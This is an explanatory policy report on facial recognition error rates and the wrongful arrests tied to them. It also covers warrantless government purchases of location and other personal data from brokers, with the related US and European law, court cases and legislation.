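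Facial recognition error rates in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years over several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists. False negatives are mostly due to poor image quality, but NIST attributes false positives mainly to similar faces and finds them even in pristine photos.

The gaps in false positives also remain large. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's tests, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. The top algorithm in March 2025 wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

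These figures don't translate directly into wrongful arrests. NIST compared pairs of good photos, while police search whole databases, and some search algorithms work differently. NIST also used country of origin as a rough substitute for race, and estimates for small groups are less reliable. The chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company put the gap between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. Researchers can't easily settle the question because they lack large collections of surveillance images labeled with people's identities and demographics. The claim that better algorithms have removed the gap is therefore too strong, but nobody knows how large the gap is in police work.

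The number of known wrongful arrests has kept rising. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* in the spring of 2026, and the ACLU counted 15 by July. Some cases that became public in 2025 and 2026 involved older arrests. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in 2021, for example, so his case is weak evidence of how current software performs.

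But at least three of the arrests took place in 2025. One was of Trevis Williams in New York, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Another was of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

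More than half of the 15 cases involved a photo lineup, which can make a false match look like solid evidence. The software picks an innocent person because they resemble the culprit. Police then add photos of other people who resemble that person and show them all to a witness. The innocent person is likely to look most like the culprit, so the witness picks them. Officers think they have two independent identifications, but both rest on the same resemblance. Better software can't fully prevent this, because a large enough database may contain a close lookalike even if the real culprit isn't in it.

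Most of the people on the list are Black, but three of those in the newer cases, Lipps, Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon (the plaintiff in the Florida lawsuit), are white. The pattern is still consistent with Turner Lee and Chin's argument, but 15 cases that happened to become public can't show how much greater the risk is for Black people. The cases are better evidence that police rely too heavily on matches.

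Some authorities have responded with rules on how police use a match. Detroit, as part of its settlement with Robert Williams, no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over his arrest for check fraud, ruling that police can't arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case hasn't gone to trial. According to the complaint, as described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the detective's department already had a policy that a match was only an investigative lead. If so, the policy wasn't enough to protect Osorio, but the prospect of personal liability may give officers a stronger reason to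 check a match before acting on it.

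## Government purchase of personal data

In 2022 Turner Lee and Chin briefly noted that agencies could buy people's location histories without a warrant. A year later, Chin made these purchases the subject of *Surveillance for Sale*. She argued that Congress should restrict both the companies that sell personal data and the agencies that buy it, because Congress had written the main limits on surveillance when agencies had to demand most records from phone companies.

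### One location record, two routes

If someone spends an hour at an addiction clinic with a phone in their pocket, the phone company has a rough record of the visit because the phone connects to nearby cell towers. A weather app on the phone may have a more precise record from GPS.

The police generally need a warrant to get location records from a phone company. The Supreme Court decided this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), as Resch (2026) explained in a *Criminal Legal News* article with the same main title as Chin's report. Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The records placed his phone near four robberies. Under the third-party doctrine, which comes from 1970s cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, people generally can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily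 give to a business. The Court refused to extend the doctrine to these location records, because a phone creates them automatically and people can hardly live without one.

The weather app may also pass its record to a data broker, who can sell it to the same police department without a judge's approval. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone companies and internet providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover app developers or data brokers. Chin pointed out that the phone company could also sell its record to a broker, who could then sell it to the police. In 2018, Senator Ron Wyden drew attention to sales of customer records to brokers by Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint.

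Government lawyers had approved buying data without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring one for purchases made for intelligence purposes, and the acting general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Chin considered the law unsettled. The *Carpenter* majority had called its ruling narrow and did not address national security, and legal scholars disagreed about how the ruling applied to purchases.

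### How brokers get the data

Brokers can collect location data from apps in two main ways, according to Resch. They can pay developers to include a software development kit, a small package of code that collects the phone's location when the app has permission to read it. They can also take part in the automatic auctions for advertising space. An app with space for an advertisement sends out a request for bids, which may include the phone's coordinates and advertising ID, a code that identifies the device. Companies in the auction can keep this information even if they lose.

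Brokers also copy public web pages and government records, buy data from each other, and sometimes buy apps for their data. A user may have agreed to let a weather app see their location, but Chin argued that this gives them little control over a broker they've never heard of. The average American uses almost 50 apps a month, so reading every privacy policy isn't realistic.

Location data can identify people even when brokers leave out names, as many do. Fog Data Science, which sells location data to police, says it doesn't collect names or email addresses, but it sells the movements of individual devices over long periods, and the owners' daily routines can identify them. The researcher Susan Landau testified that four data points are often enough to identify someone. When the *New York Times* obtained more than 50 billion anonymized location points from 2016 and 2017, it almost instantly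 identified Secret Service agents and Defense Department officials.

### What agencies bought

Chin's strongest evidence was a government report on commercially available information, the intelligence agencies' term for data that anyone can buy. An advisory panel gave the report to the Director of National Intelligence in January 2022, and the director's office declassified it in June 2023, the month Chin published hers. The panel found that the data had clear intelligence value but could also enable blackmail and harassment. It also found that some agencies had no proper privacy safeguards for the data, and that the intelligence community didn't fully know what its 18 members were buying. The panel acknowledged that agencies had bought the same kind of location records that *Carpenter* was about.

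Chin's evidence about police and immigration agencies came mostly from contracts, news reports and companies' marketing, which show more about what was for sale than about how agencies used it. Fog advertised location histories going back to 2017 for less than $10,000 a year, a price a small police department could afford. It claimed to cover more than 250 million American devices. Another broker, Venntel, had sold phone locations to immigration and border agencies for tracking people near the Mexican border. Others had reportedly sold data from Muslim prayer apps to defense contractors.

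Later in 2023, DHS released an internal report that found several of its agencies had broken federal law when they bought phone location data, according to *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface. The agencies had not followed even the weak rules that applied to such purchases.

### Rules for the seller and the buyer

Chin took her model from a 2012 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Under its "double-door" approach, a company needs legal authority to hand over personal data to a government agency, and the agency needs separate authority to receive it.

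On the seller's side, Chin wanted data minimization for all companies, including limits on what they infer about people. Brokers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would run a single website where people could opt out of all their data transfers, similar to the existing Do Not Call Registry for telemarketing. Companies would also have to name everyone they share data with.

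Agencies buying data would need warrants and would have to limit how long they kept it and what else they used it for. Every year they would report how often they bought data, from whom and why, and how often it contributed to an arrest or another adverse action. After an investigation, they would usually have to notify identifiable people whose sensitive data they had obtained. Until Congress passed such rules, Chin wanted agencies to stop buying from brokers or get warrants voluntarily. This was the least realistic part of the plan, because agencies would be giving up a useful practice that their own lawyers had approved.

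She thought purpose limits could work for companies but not for governments. A shop needs only a few details to fill an order, but a government's purposes, such as preventing crime or protecting national security, are so broad that almost any data might help. European privacy law limits brokers to legitimate purposes, but these include tasks in the public interest, so police can still buy commercial data. Chin's main concern was the amount of data. Brokers offer billions of data points, mostly about people who pose no threat. Under a purpose limit, an agency with a good reason could search all of them, whereas a warrant requires evidence to justify the particular search.

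The plan also depends on how the law defines a data broker. A law that covers only sales would miss companies that provide data for free. Kochava offered free samples of people's locations, and Clearview AI offered free trials of its facial recognition. A broker might also help the police for free in the hope of political favor, or because it shares their views on immigration or abortion. Chin preferred the Federal Trade Commission's 2014 definition, which includes companies that "resell or share" information.

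This was one of her objections to the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the best-known bill on government purchases. Senators and representatives from both parties introduced it in 2021. If existing law would require a court order to demand certain records from a phone company or similar business, the bill would require the same order to get them from a broker. Chin found several gaps:

- It covered only exchanges for money or "anything of value".
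- It didn't protect people outside the United States who aren't Americans.
- Its definition of a customer record might leave out biometric data, algorithmic inferences, public information and data about people who weren't customers of the service.
- It banned the purchase of data that companies had obtained by deception or in breach of their terms of service, but many privacy policies vaguely disclose such sharing, which could make it legitimate.

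### The case for letting agencies buy

Purchased data can do a lot of good. The agency that runs Medicare, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs have used combined data to predict fraudulent or mistaken payments. A warrant requirement is poorly suited to this work because an agency that screens every claim for signs of fraud has no probable cause against anyone when it starts.

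Chin acknowledged these benefits but warned that agencies could use the same data for other purposes. Her example was CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database with addresses, vehicle registrations and utility records for at least 400 million people. The company promoted it as a source of credit histories for people without credit cards, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly used it until 2021 to help deport people. That risk is a good reason to restrict reuse, but it doesn't explain how the IRS could screen tax returns if it needed a warrant. Her moratorium had no exception for fraud detection, so it could have stopped useful work as well as the tracking she objected to.

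Opponents of restrictions also argue that the government should be able to buy what everyone else can. In their view, if advertisers and foreign spies can buy a person's location history, the FBI should be able to as well. In Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson described this as the standard argument for unrestricted purchases. Orin Kerr, another law professor, has argued that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant to buy information from a willing seller.

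Tokson (2024) replied that sensitive phone data is still private in practice, because app permission screens usually don't mention that companies may sell it. He concluded that the government violates the Fourth Amendment when it buys this data. The government's power to arrest and deport people is also a practical reason to treat it differently from advertisers.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compared the purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison takes for granted that brokers have no right to sell the data. A landlord cannot legally let the police search a tenant's home, but a broker can often legally sell location data. Chin's proposed rules for sellers would take away much of that right. They would also weaken the objection about equal access, because private buyers would have much less to buy.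 That objection would be much stronger if Congress restricted only government buyers.

### TikTok and foreign buyers

Chin made a similar argument about TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Many politicians wanted to ban it because China's government could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data. CSIS's *Banning TikTok Will Not Solve U.S. Online Disinformation Problems* restated her argument in March 2024 that many other apps collected similar information and faced few limits on sending it abroad, and that China could buy it from brokers. CSIS's *U.S. Digital Privacy Troubles Do Not Start or End with TikTok* added that American agencies were buying app location data too.

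In 2016, the company PlanetRisk showed that the risk was real when it accidentally detected American military operations in Syria by tracking soldiers' phones in commercial data. But Chin acknowledged that nobody could measure how much data brokers were selling to foreign governments. Brokers also don't necessarily have everything TikTok has, such as private messages. Supporters of a ban also worried about Chinese influence over what users see. She showed that a ban wouldn't be enough to protect Americans' data, but not that it would achieve nothing.

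In February 2024, President Biden signed an executive order to restrict sales of Americans' data to hostile countries. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Biden's Ambitious Executive Order Does More for Data Security than Banning TikTok* argues that the order is better targeted than a TikTok ban. Justice Department rules under the order took effect in April 2025.

Congress passed two laws in April 2024. One required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The other, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, banned data brokers from transferring sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. *Impending TikTok ban fails to address the threats it seeks to solve*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, argued that the second law was better because it addressed data sales without restricting speech. But that law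 defines a broker as a company that provides data "for valuable consideration", so it doesn't cover data given away for free, a gap Chin had warned about.

In January 2026, a majority American-owned joint venture took over TikTok's US operations, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent in the venture. American data brokers now face tighter limits on selling location data to a Chinese company than on selling it to the FBI.

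### Courts and Congress since 2023

*Surveillance for Sale* discussed an early ruling in the case of Okello Chatrie, whom police had linked to a bank robbery using a geofence warrant. The warrant required Google to identify phones near the bank around the time of the crime. The Supreme Court later ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that getting this location data from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It rejected the government's arguments that a couple of hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had voluntarily shared it with Google. Google's records could locate a phone to within about 20 meters roughly every two minutes, which made them more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*.

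The Court didn't decide whether the government can buy such data without a warrant. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argued that the Court's reasoning leaves little room for the practice, since people don't knowingly share their movements with brokers either. But ICE also argues that the data it buys has advertising IDs rather than phone numbers, which is a weak defense if a few locations can identify a phone's owner. Courts may still take years to settle the question, because agencies buy data in secret and few people learn they have something to challenge. Laperruque and Ringrose thought Congress could act faster.

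Congress has not enacted the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In 2025, Montana became the first state to pass a version, according to *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026). Two surveillance bills now in the House include the federal act. One, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026, has been in committee since March 5 (BillTrack50, 2026). The other, H.R. 7901, would combine the act with a four-year extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

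Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, including messages that Americans send to those foreigners. It doesn't govern data purchases, but reformers have tried to attach a purchase ban to its renewal because the government badly wants the program to continue. Congress couldn't agree, and the law lapsed on June 12, 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, under approvals a court gave before the lapse.

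The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January, while Wyden insists on major reforms. Supporters may put the renewal in the annual defense bill, but this was still undecided on November 18, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In *EFF to Congress*, Guariglia (2026) objected to including the renewal in a bill that Congress has to pass. If Congress quickly renews the law without a purchase ban, reformers would lose their best chance to get one.

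Agencies have kept buying personal data. EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a joint letter sent to Senate committees in August, cited reports that DHS and ICE had signed a new multiyear agreement for access to CLEAR, the database Chin had used as her example. AI could make such purchases more valuable because it can connect records that no human analyst would have time to read. POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* cited warnings from leading AI developers that the technology greatly increases the risk of warrantless mass surveillance.

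### Purchases by European intelligence services

In 2023, Chin warned that European privacy law reduced the supply of commercial data without stopping governments from buying it. In a study published on June 16, 2026, Interface found much the same problem. At least three Hungarian intelligence services had used Webloc, a tool that tracks phones through advertising data, since 2022. Norway's oversight committee had concluded that the country's intelligence service was buying communications metadata unlawfully. German journalists had shown how easily anyone could buy 3.6 billion location points, including the movements of military and intelligence staff.

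Interface also surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies. Only one country's delegation said it was told about new contracts for commercial data, and none could block or delay them. None had audited how agencies pass purchased data to each other or to foreign partners. The study can't establish how much data European services buy because the officials responsible for checking often don't know. Interface recommended warrants for purchased data and rules that apply before an agency signs a contract. Chin had asked for similar limits on American agencies. Her double-door model came from Germany, but Interface found that German law doesn't fully regulate these purchases either.
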